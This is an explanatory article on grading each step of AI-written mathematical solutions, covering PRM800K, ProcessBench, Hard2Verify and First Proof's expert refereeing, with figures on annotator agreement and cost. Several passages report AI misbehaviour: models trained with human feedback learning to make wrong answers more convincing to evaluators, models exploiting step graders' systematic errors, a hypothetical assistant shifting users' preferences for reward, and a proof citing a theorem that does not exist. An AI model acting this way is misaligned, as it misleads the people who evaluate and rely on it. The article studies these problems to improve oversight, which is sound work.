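# Grading reasoning steps that human annotators cannot judge: expert panels, decomposition, trained graders and formal proof checking

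## What step grading is and where human graders run out

Step grading is a way of training and checking AI language models in which each step of a written solution gets its own mark. Models that solve problems in mathematics or programming usually write out their working before they answer, so a developer can reward the answer, the working or both. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A step is one numbered unit of the argument that can be right or wrong by itself, and a step label is its mark, usually correct or incorrect. A second model can learn to assign these labels if it is trained on enough of them. This model is called a step grader, or, in the technical literature, also a process reward model or step-level verifier. Human annotators provided the first labels, so the method depends on their ability to tell a sound step from an unsound one, but language models now write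 proofs that trained mathematicians need hours to check.

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, includes one about a man named Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One model's solution, lightly tidied, had two steps:

1. Tyrion goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
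2. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.

The final answer, twelve, is correct, but step 2 is nonsense apart from its multiplication. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, while a working step grader marks step 2 incorrect.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) printed the solution as a deliberately bad example from a model they had rewarded only for correct final answers. Of the problems this model got right, 19.8% had at least one wrong step in the working, against 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models' final-answer error rates were nearly equal, at 23.5% and 22.3%. The step figures are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if only errors marked by both annotators count, and rises to 31.7% if errors marked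 by either one count.

Developers want step grading mainly because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward reinforces any route to a good result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes this as an alignment benefit, separate from any gain in accuracy. The problem with outcome rewards is easier to see outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which could get more reward by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Grading each action individually would not reward that later shift. Step grading is also useful on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Marking such an attempt wrong therefore gives little information, while a step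 label shows where the error is.

Uesato and colleagues caution that none of this guarantees that the written working is the computation that produced the answer. They also note that grading steps can require more expertise than grading outcomes. Anyone can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power consumption, but scoring each design decision takes someone who knows how to design chips.

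### PRM800K

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in May 2023, is the historical baseline for step grading with human labels. With help from the data company Scale, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each step was marked positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct and reasonable, and any computations in it were easy to verify. A positive step also made progress toward the solution. All other steps were negative. Under a literal reading of these instructions, a correct step counted as negative if the annotator could not easily verify it.

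The annotators had the final answer to each problem but no worked solution to compare with, because the researchers did not want to bias them toward one route. Before the main phase, which produced about 95% of the data, each annotator had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. In the main phase, annotators stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step. Altogether, they produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Lightman and colleagues then dropped the quality-control items and all labels from tasks that annotators could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

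Most of the solutions shown to annotators were chosen because they ended in a wrong answer but scored well with the current step grader. Software found the wrong answers by comparing each final answer with the known one. The grader must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labels on its steps are more useful than labels on obvious blunders. This selection method needs a final answer to check, which a proof does not have.

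To train the grader, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict the label after each step. The product of the step probabilities gave a score for the whole solution: the estimated chance that every step was correct. For each of 500 held-out MATH problems they generated up to 1,860 solutions and kept the one with the highest score, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. On questions from recent American school and competition exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step grader picked a right answer 72.9% of the time. A grader trained on final answers managed 63.8%, and a simple majority vote among the solutions 61.3%. (The two graders' training sets differed in size and selection, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with their large grader standing in for the annotators, and step labels won there too.)

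That is good evidence that the grader was useful for choosing among solutions to competition problems. It is weaker evidence that the labels were correct, because the independent check was on final answers, and a right answer proves little about the step before it, as the example of Tyrion's masks shows. The researchers also did not train the solution-writing model against the grader, which is where a flawed grader does the most harm.

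### Agreement falls as problems get harder

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used harder problems and better-qualified annotators. The benchmark consists of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and the task is to find the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination for the job. They still hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem, and the speed and quality of their work suffered, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

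Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always for this reason. For the remaining solutions, the table gives the share on which the first three annotators agreed. Its last column gives the share of correct-answer solutions in which the annotators found a wrong step.

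| Source of the problems | First three agree, solution has an error | First three agree, solution is correct | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls with difficulty in both columns, and since the most disputed solutions are missing, the true figures must be lower. Part of the fall in the first column is due to solution length. Faulty solutions average 8.6 steps for Omni-MATH problems and 5.3 for GSM8K, so graders have more places to mark the first error. The last column matters more for anyone who relies on outcome rewards, because about half of the right answers on the hardest set came with faulty working.

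Human annotators agree least about solutions that reach the right final answer. Uesato and colleagues studied grade-school arithmetic and accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators. In a set with many wrong answers, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. In a set where every final answer was right, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the working was sound. But most of that working was sound, so two annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34.

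### Cost, random error, competence and persuasion

Complaints about human step labels tend to run together four problems that have different remedies.

One limit on human grading is cost, which more money can solve. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps of competition mathematics for *Hard2Verify*, roughly 16 minutes a step. In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* still described human step annotation as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. To save money, researchers usually let a model continue from each step several times and call the step correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer, as V, Rathee and Anand (2025) explain in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. This method still judges a step by the final answer, so it would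 pass a false step such as "there are 2 days in a day" if a continuation reached the right answer anyway. On ProcessBench, the open step graders of 2024, several of them built this way, did worse than a grader that Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned on PRM800K. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a grader trained on machine-made pseudo-labels. Even the better older graders do worse on harder material, and one that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

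Random errors are slips by a competent person. For example, one annotator for Uesato and colleagues marked a sound solution wrong because of a blank line before the answer. A second look removes most such mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately and then discussed their disagreements, and very few stayed unresolved.

Small error rates still add up over a long argument. If each label is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every label on a solution of *n* steps is right is 0.97 to the power *n*. That is 76% for nine steps and 40% for thirty, so six in ten thirty-step solutions have at least one false label. To label every step correctly in 90% of them, annotators would need to be right about 99.65% of the time. Three annotators voting on each step can exceed that accuracy if their errors are independent. Their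 majority is right 99.7% of the time, which raises the share of thirty-step solutions with no false labels from 40% to 92%.

That condition is doubtful. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) draws on crowdsourcing research which finds that annotation errors are structured and predictable, though many methods for handling them assume that labels flip at random. If errors cluster in a few difficult solutions, more than 40% of the thirty-step solutions will have no annotation errors, but the ones with errors will be the difficult ones. And if the same step misleads all three annotators in the same way, the vote won't correct the error.

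Lack of competence produces that kind of shared error. In fewer than 1% of ProcessBench cases, the annotators agreed that every step was correct although the final answer did not match the reference. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, but these cases came mostly from the Olympiad-level problems, where experts are likely to miss the same errors, and they were found only because a reference answer was available. The annotator ceiling is the difficulty beyond which the available annotators can no longer label steps reliably. It depends on the group of annotators and the kind of task, and adding more people with the same training does not raise it.

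Persuasive writing can lead human graders to accept wrong answers even on problems they are able to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested evaluators on the output of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form of training that rewards answers people rate highly. Wrong answers became more convincing after training. The share that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. These evaluators judged whole answers rather than single steps, but a fluent false step could plausibly mislead them too. Trained step graders have a similar weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that, because these graders learn from imperfect labels, a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic mistakes and score higher without reasoning any better.

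### What counts as raising the ceiling

A method raises the annotator ceiling only if it yields correct labels on steps that the original annotators could not judge. More labels at the same difficulty do not count, however cheap or clean they are. The method must also leave people a task they can do, rather than replace one judgement beyond them with another elsewhere in the work. Somebody must also have checked the labels against an independent standard, one whose mistakes do not come from the same source as the labels' mistakes. Agreement among annotators with the same training does not qualify, nor does a grader's accuracy on labels from the people who taught it.

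ProcessBench partly solved this by giving mathematicians a reference solution. Those who had been hesitating could then proceed, because they could compare the argument with a known solution. But Zheng and colleagues could check the resulting labels only against final answers, and the method works only for problems that somebody has already solved.

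## Hard2Verify: trained mathematicians label proofs step by step

If the available annotators cannot judge a step, the obvious remedy is to hire better-qualified ones. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce did this in 2025 for Hard2Verify, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Almost four in five of its solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so a grader usually has no final answer to check.

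The researchers took 80 problems, all released in 2024 or 2025, from ten competitions. Nearly half come from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and twelve from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one solution per problem, in steps and without web search or code. The researchers kept 200 of these 240 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and dropped broken outputs and solutions made of a few long, dense steps. Dense steps are hard to judge, so the benchmark is probably a little easier to label than the proofs models write unprompted.

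Turing, a company that supplies experts for AI training data, provided 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solution and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed.

Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and review took another 63, for a total of about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take more than 210,000 hours, or about a hundred people working full time for a year. A large developer might be able to pay for that if it could find enough trained mathematicians.

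### A step inherits the errors before it

The annotators graded as in competitions where only a fully correct solution earns full marks. They marked a step incorrect if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. In the instructions' toy example, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 is incorrect even though its addition is right, because it uses the 3 from step 1. Annotators also had to check that every cited theorem applied, and that when a solution dismissed a case with a phrase like "by a similar argument", a similar argument did work.

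Labels in PRM800K and ProcessBench end at the first error, but Hard2Verify also labels later steps, so one mistake can lead to several steps being marked incorrect. In total, 780 steps (42%) are incorrect. The published scores imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, so a faulty solution has about five incorrect steps on average, though not necessarily five separate mistakes. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

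An annotator's mistakes spread in the same way. Someone who wrongly rejects step 3 must also reject every step that depends on it, and someone who misses a real error in step 3 will probably accept the later steps that rely on it. The 1,860 labels therefore contain less information than 1,860 independent labels would.

A proof that omits a case has no sentence to mark as wrong, so the instructions told annotators to reject either the last step or the step that states the incomplete intermediate result. Because this placement is a convention, a grader that finds the gap but rejects a different step loses points. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, acknowledge that these labels record where an error is but not what is wrong. A grader can therefore score well by rejecting the right step for a bad reason.

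### Three errors in the solutions

One of the problems asks for all sequences of positive integers with the following property: for some polynomial *P*, putting any term of the sequence into *P* gives the product of the next *k* terms. (*P* must have degree *k*, leading coefficient 1 and no negative coefficients.) A model's solution looked at the differences between neighbouring terms and described them using powers of the roots of this equation:

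*r*ᵏ + *r*ᵏ⁻¹ + … + *r* − *k* = 0

One root is 1, and step 3 was the claim that all the others have absolute value below 1. If so, their powers would shrink toward zero and the differences would converge to a constant, as the solution required. But for *k* = 2 the left side is (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2), so −2 is also a root, and its powers grow in absolute value.

The claim is backwards for every *k*. If a root has absolute value 1 or less, then *k* powers of it, each with absolute value at most 1, must add up to *k*. That can happen only if every power equals 1, so the root is 1. All the other roots therefore have absolute value above 1. Under the strict rule, step 3 is incorrect, and so is everything that relies on the constant differences.

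A language model found this error, and *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) printed the model's explanation. The check takes a minute once somebody suggests trying *k* = 2, but the expert spends their time noticing that this sentence, among several plausible ones, needs checking.

Pandit and colleagues quote human annotators on two other solutions. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal for a single input and then treated them as the same polynomial. The annotator objected that they were equal "only at one point", so their coefficients did not have to match. (*x*² and 2*x* are both 4 at *x* = 2, but they are different polynomials.) In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. It also invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, on how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out, without giving the estimate the argument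 needed. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, accepted both faulty steps as the grader.

### Weak graders pass nearly everything

In 2025 the team tested 29 graders: six models trained to score steps and 23 general language models with a grading prompt. Since 58% of the steps are correct, a grader that passes every step is right 58% of the time. The researchers therefore measured separately the share of correct steps that a grader passes (*p*) and the share of incorrect steps that it catches (*q*). Balanced accuracy is the average of *p* and *q*, and balanced F1 is 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), which is low if either share is low. A grader that passes every step has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0%.

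| Grader (2025) | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 |

Almost all the variation is in the middle column. Even the weak graders pass sound steps, because they pass nearly every step.

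Hard2Verify and ProcessBench both include the task of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialist step grader from Alibaba, scored less than half as much on this task in Hard2Verify as in ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 in ProcessBench to 2.5 in Hard2Verify. Harder problems explain only part of the drop. Hard2Verify also uses solutions from stronger models, includes more proofs and has stricter standards for justification.

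How hard a solution is to grade depends on which model wrote it, because better models make subtler mistakes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions and also served as graders. All three caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the same is true of human graders, annotators who can grade solutions from this year's models may fail to grade next year's models on the same problems.

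Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one, because on most problems a model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This comparison favours checking. A grader that marks every step as correct agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that were written correctly, so its two shares are equal even though it has caught no errors. A grader that catches just one error, with no false alarms, therefore makes checking look easier.

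### The best scores have barely moved since 2025

Wang and colleagues repeated the original test with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, against GPT-5's 85.8. With their own, more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The new prompt probably accounts for some of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 with the original prompt but only about 69 with the new one.

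*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which trained its own graders using machine-checked proofs, reports scores for newer models on whole solutions, where a single incorrect step makes the solution incorrect. Balanced accuracy was 86.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 85.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.1 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.0 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5 scored 89.7 in the 2025 test. The scores are weak evidence for ranking these models, because the settings differed and only 42 solutions were sound, so wrongly rejecting one of them lowers a grader's score by 1.2 points.

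Small open models still score much lower. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness (2026)* reports an F1 of 33.4 for an eight-billion-parameter model, even after an adjustment meant to improve its grading.

The top scores have not risen, which is odd because, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note, AI systems began to solve long-standing open problems over the same period. The competition problems and their official solutions were also public by mid-2025, which should, if anything, have helped the newer models. Grading may have improved more slowly than proving. Some of the remaining disagreements may also be the annotators' mistakes, or depend on conventions such as where to mark a missing case. A grader loses a point each time it corrects an annotator's mistake. New experts would have to judge the disputed steps to find out how often this happens.

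### What the reference solutions contributed

The official solutions gave annotators the final answer, where there was one, and a route known to succeed. When a model took that route, annotators could compare the two arguments claim by claim. But their instructions warned that a problem may have several valid approaches, so a proof could differ from the official solution and still be correct. When a model took another route, annotators had to decide for themselves whether each step followed, and the official solution helped mainly by showing where the problem was difficult. Judging those steps required mathematical training, as in the objection about the two polynomials.

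Pandit and colleagues did not have experts label the steps without official solutions, or less qualified people label them with the solutions, so it is unknown how much of the result is due to training and how much to the solutions. ProcessBench's annotators were hesitant before they had reference solutions, which suggests that the solutions matter a great deal.

Hard2Verify's annotators were better qualified than PRM800K's and labelled harder steps. Somebody had already solved every problem before they began, so Hard2Verify does not show people labelling steps that are too hard for any human. People checking research-level proofs often have no earlier solution to help them, and in the First Proof project specialists referee whole proofs without marking each step.

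The labels also lack an independent test. The reviewers used the same instructions and official solutions as the annotators whose work they checked, and Pandit and colleagues publish no figure for how often reviewers and annotators disagreed. Most of the solutions have no final answer to check the labels against. Annotators were allowed to consult language models, and an annotator who relied on one could accept the same false step that a similar model later accepts as a grader.

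### What several annotators add

A majority vote among three annotators is wrong when two or all three of them mislabel the step. If each annotator errs independently with probability *e*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, which is 2.8% when *e* is 10%.

Now suppose that half of each annotator's errors come from something none of the three knows, such as a condition in a theorem they all half remember. Each still errs 10% of the time, but on 5% of steps all three are wrong together. The majority now errs about 5.8% of the time, roughly twice as often as when the errors were independent.

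Voting can even do harm when errors are subtle, because the majority overrules an annotator who is the only one to notice a flaw. If three annotators each independently have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 35% of the time.

Model graders show the same pattern on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B grade each solution quickly up to 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, but this was not meaningfully better than a single quick reading. Giving the model more time to think during one reading raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. Wang and colleagues found that majority votes among several models caught only 38% to 63% of the incorrect steps, because the models seldom objected to the same steps. Collecting every objection worked much better. When three copies of gpt-oss-120B first graded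 separately and then discussed their objections, their joint score was 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy. Barkallah and colleagues pooled the objections from eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini and found around 90% of the labelled errors, but with more false alarms.

Hard2Verify's annotators used review rather than voting. Review suits this kind of error because a single reviewer who sees a flaw can explain it to the others. But someone in the group has to see the flaw first, so when a proof depends on theory that none of them has studied, one specialist in that theory is more useful than another round of review.

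## First Proof: specialists referee research-level proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. Somebody has solved each problem, but the solution is not public, so a model cannot have memorized it. The project ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. Since June, specialists in the relevant field have judged each proof as a whole, much as they would for a journal, and their reports explain where an argument fails.

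The February batch had no referees, and nobody could settle how well the models had done. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions and kept the answers encrypted while anyone could attempt the questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both posted attempts at all ten. OpenAI raised its count of probable successes from five to six, and then mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Google's system also seemed to have solved six, but experts disagreed about one of them, as Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences writes that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

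Refereeing these proofs is difficult partly because mathematicians normally take fluent use of technical terms as a sign that the writer understands them, and that inference fails with these models. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that the typical reaction is, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

### Four grades and one rule

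*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Each problem came with a human proof of at most eight pages, which another specialist had refereed. The contributors had tried their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 for up to 30 minutes, and none of these models solved any of the ten.

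The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and make it check and revise its work. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, and each solution could be at most 12 pages long. One harness, ProofCouncil, lost its solution to problem 6 because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

The problem authors suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations the organizers had three per problem, or 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution. A random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, replaced the name of the system that wrote it. Referees could ask one another for clarification but had to reach their own judgments. The editors then combined their recommendations into one verdict.

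Referees could grade a solution as "essentially flawless", as needing minor revisions, as needing major revisions, or as deserving rejection. The first two grades passed. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to treat a mathematical error as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the fix. The editors also said that referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

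The table gives the editors' verdicts and the cost of running each system.

| System (June) | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

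Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. Because of the editors' second instruction, "minor revisions" can mean either a proof with small errors or a correct proof with terrible citations. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, line by line in places, even using the same labels, and never cited it. It passed because the mathematics was right, though a journal would probably have rejected a human submission like that.

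### Citations in place of the hardest step

The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest step, often with a citation or a reference to "standard arguments". Only someone who knows the literature can tell whether such an omission is harmless.

Problem 5 is to determine whether a process that changes randomly over time has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof (submission 5C). At the point it called key, it cited a published result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning that it can fail on a set to which the invariant measure gives zero probability.

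A toy example shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a process wanders at random inside one of two sealed rooms and can never cross to the other. One invariant measure puts all its probability in room 1. Under this measure, the process stays in room 1 from almost every starting point, because the exceptions, the starting points in room 2, have zero probability. But room 2 has its own invariant measure, so the invariant measure isn't unique. Proving that the process stays in room 1 from every starting point would rule out a sealed second room. Proving it only for almost every starting point would not, so it can't establish uniqueness.

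All three referees rejected 5C, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. ProofCouncil (5A) proved the kind of result it needed instead of citing one, and all three referees called its solution essentially flawless. The solution took a different route from the human proof, so the referees could not simply compare the two line by line.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 4, submission 4C, contains a cruder error. The problem, from the geometer Larry Guth, is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The submission quotes a theorem that is essentially equivalent to the statement it was supposed to prove, attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduces the answer in a few easy steps. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. A step grader that does not check citations would pass the whole solution. Anyone who looks up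 the proposition can see that it states something else, but it takes a specialist to tell whether the quoted theorem is a known result with the wrong reference or is essentially the problem itself.

Problem 3 involves a set of coins that each land heads with probability *p*. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. For example, *p* = 0.4 fails. With three equally weighted coins, at least two must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is only 0.352.

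The UCLA harness (3B) and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (3C) both reduced the problem to two lemmas and cited papers that contain neither lemma. The referees found a counterexample to one of the lemmas in 3B. They also noted that a slightly weaker version of a lemma in 3C would amount to a form of Csóka's conjecture, which nobody has proved. A grader could discover that the lemmas were missing by checking the references, but would need to know the field's open problems to recognize the connection to Csóka's conjecture.

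ProofCouncil passed problem 3 with an incomplete answer. The contributors' own answer is also incomplete. They proved that the inequality holds for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil did not prove it for the contributors' range, but did prove it for other families of values, one of them apparently new, and gave counterexamples for larger *p*. All three referees recommended minor revisions. They had to judge both whether the mathematics was correct and how much of an answer was enough.

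### How often the referees disagreed

In 22 of the 39 editorial summaries, all the referees who gave a grade agreed. Two summaries describe a split between neighbouring grades. One referee thought ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless while the other wanted minor revisions, and the referees of its solution to problem 8 debated between major revisions and rejection. Neither split affects whether the solution passed. The other 15 summaries do not list individual grades.

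Barkallah and colleagues later turned the June reports into a dataset for testing AI graders. They dropped one system, almost certainly Momus, because its proofs had so many errors, and then kept only proofs that every referee had failed or every referee had called essentially flawless. This left 13 failures, the same number that the editors had failed among the other three systems, so no referee wanted to pass any of those 13. (Barkallah and colleagues describe the failures as unanimous "major revisions", but the number only makes sense if it includes rejections.) The referees were unanimous on only three of the five solutions that the editors called essentially flawless, which suggests that the referees disagreed mainly about how polished the passing proofs were.

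The referees agreed much more than ProcessBench's annotators did on Olympiad problems, but those annotators had to name the first wrong step, and it is easier to agree that a proof fails than to agree where. The referees were also in the same building and could talk to each other. At least one of them seems to have judged solutions to his own problem. A review of problem 2 complains that a solution cites other papers but not "mine", and the missing paper is Schwartz's.

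Some verdicts were easy because the answer was known. Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to problems 1 and 8, so the referees knew its proofs were wrong before finding an error in them. They could not have rejected the proofs this way if the problems had been open. No one has published an independent test of the verdicts, such as having a second panel grade the same solutions without seeing the human proofs.

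### Separate scores in October

For the third batch, 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 to grade five systems on ten new problems. This time the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof that used others' ideas without credit no longer got the same grade as a proof with a small mistake.

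Under the October rules, an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank page or a result marked as partial got zero for correctness. In June, referees had rejected both ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4, which was openly marked as incomplete, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to 5C, which was presented as a full proof. The October rules would have given ProofCouncil's solution a zero and allowed a negative score for ChatGPT's, because three specialists had to spend time finding its flaw. If a correct proof earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only if the proof's chance of being correct was above one half.

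*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports how many of the ten problems each system passed, counting a problem as passed if the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil passed nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven without a harness. MerLean, an academic harness built partly on Astra, passed only four, so a harness does not always help. Anthropic's harness, Siege, passed three and submitted nothing for some of the others, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none.

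The correct proofs were often hard to read. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. The referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and in four of Astra's. Poor writing makes grading slower and less reliable. One June referee approved a proof as technically flawless but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

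ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, and Humanize cost about $2,000. Astra cost $36, less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost in June. First Proof also says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the editors had passed only six of its solutions. The seventh is presumably the lost solution to problem 6, which the organizers thought would plausibly have passed. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed.

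### Too few specialists for a training set

These proofs now cost far less to write than to check. Astra's ten October solutions cost $3.60 each. In June, 30 specialists spent two days checking 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of specialist time per solution, compared with two and a half hours for Hard2Verify. Lauren Williams, another organizer, called the work "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

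At the June rate, refereeing 75,000 research-level proofs, as many as the solutions labeled in PRM800K, would take about 500 years of full-time work. Paying referees more would help only up to a point, because an expert on matroids cannot replace an expert on von Neumann algebras. A referee of problem 10 wrote that only a limited number of people could understand ProofCouncil's solution at all.

The meeting also produced few of the labels that a step grader needs. From the 13 failed proofs in their dataset, Barkallah and colleagues extracted 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage and an explanation. These labels are more informative than a bare "incorrect", but there are too few to train a grader, though they can test one. Their method, which has GPT-5.5 rewrite a proof as small self-contained blocks and check each block, found 66% of the errors in one run. About three quarters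 of its objections matched something the referees had raised, as judged by another run of GPT-5.5. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71%.

This is a reason for caution about results that no specialist has refereed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model passed the Ansatz system on all ten June problems, one of them with a partial result. Ansatz is newer than the UCLA harness, which the referees passed on five, and the teams behind the two systems overlap. Ansatz may well be better, but the paper itself distinguishes these results from expert validation.

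Proofs of hundreds of pages would be harder still to referee. Each June referee wrote about three or four reports in two days, so a solution of at most 12 pages took roughly half to three quarters of a day. At that pace, a 300-page proof would take each referee about three or four working weeks. It would probably take longer, because the June referees knew the correct answer and had a short human proof for comparison. There is already plenty of refereeing to do. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, only 42% came with complete machine-checkable proofs.

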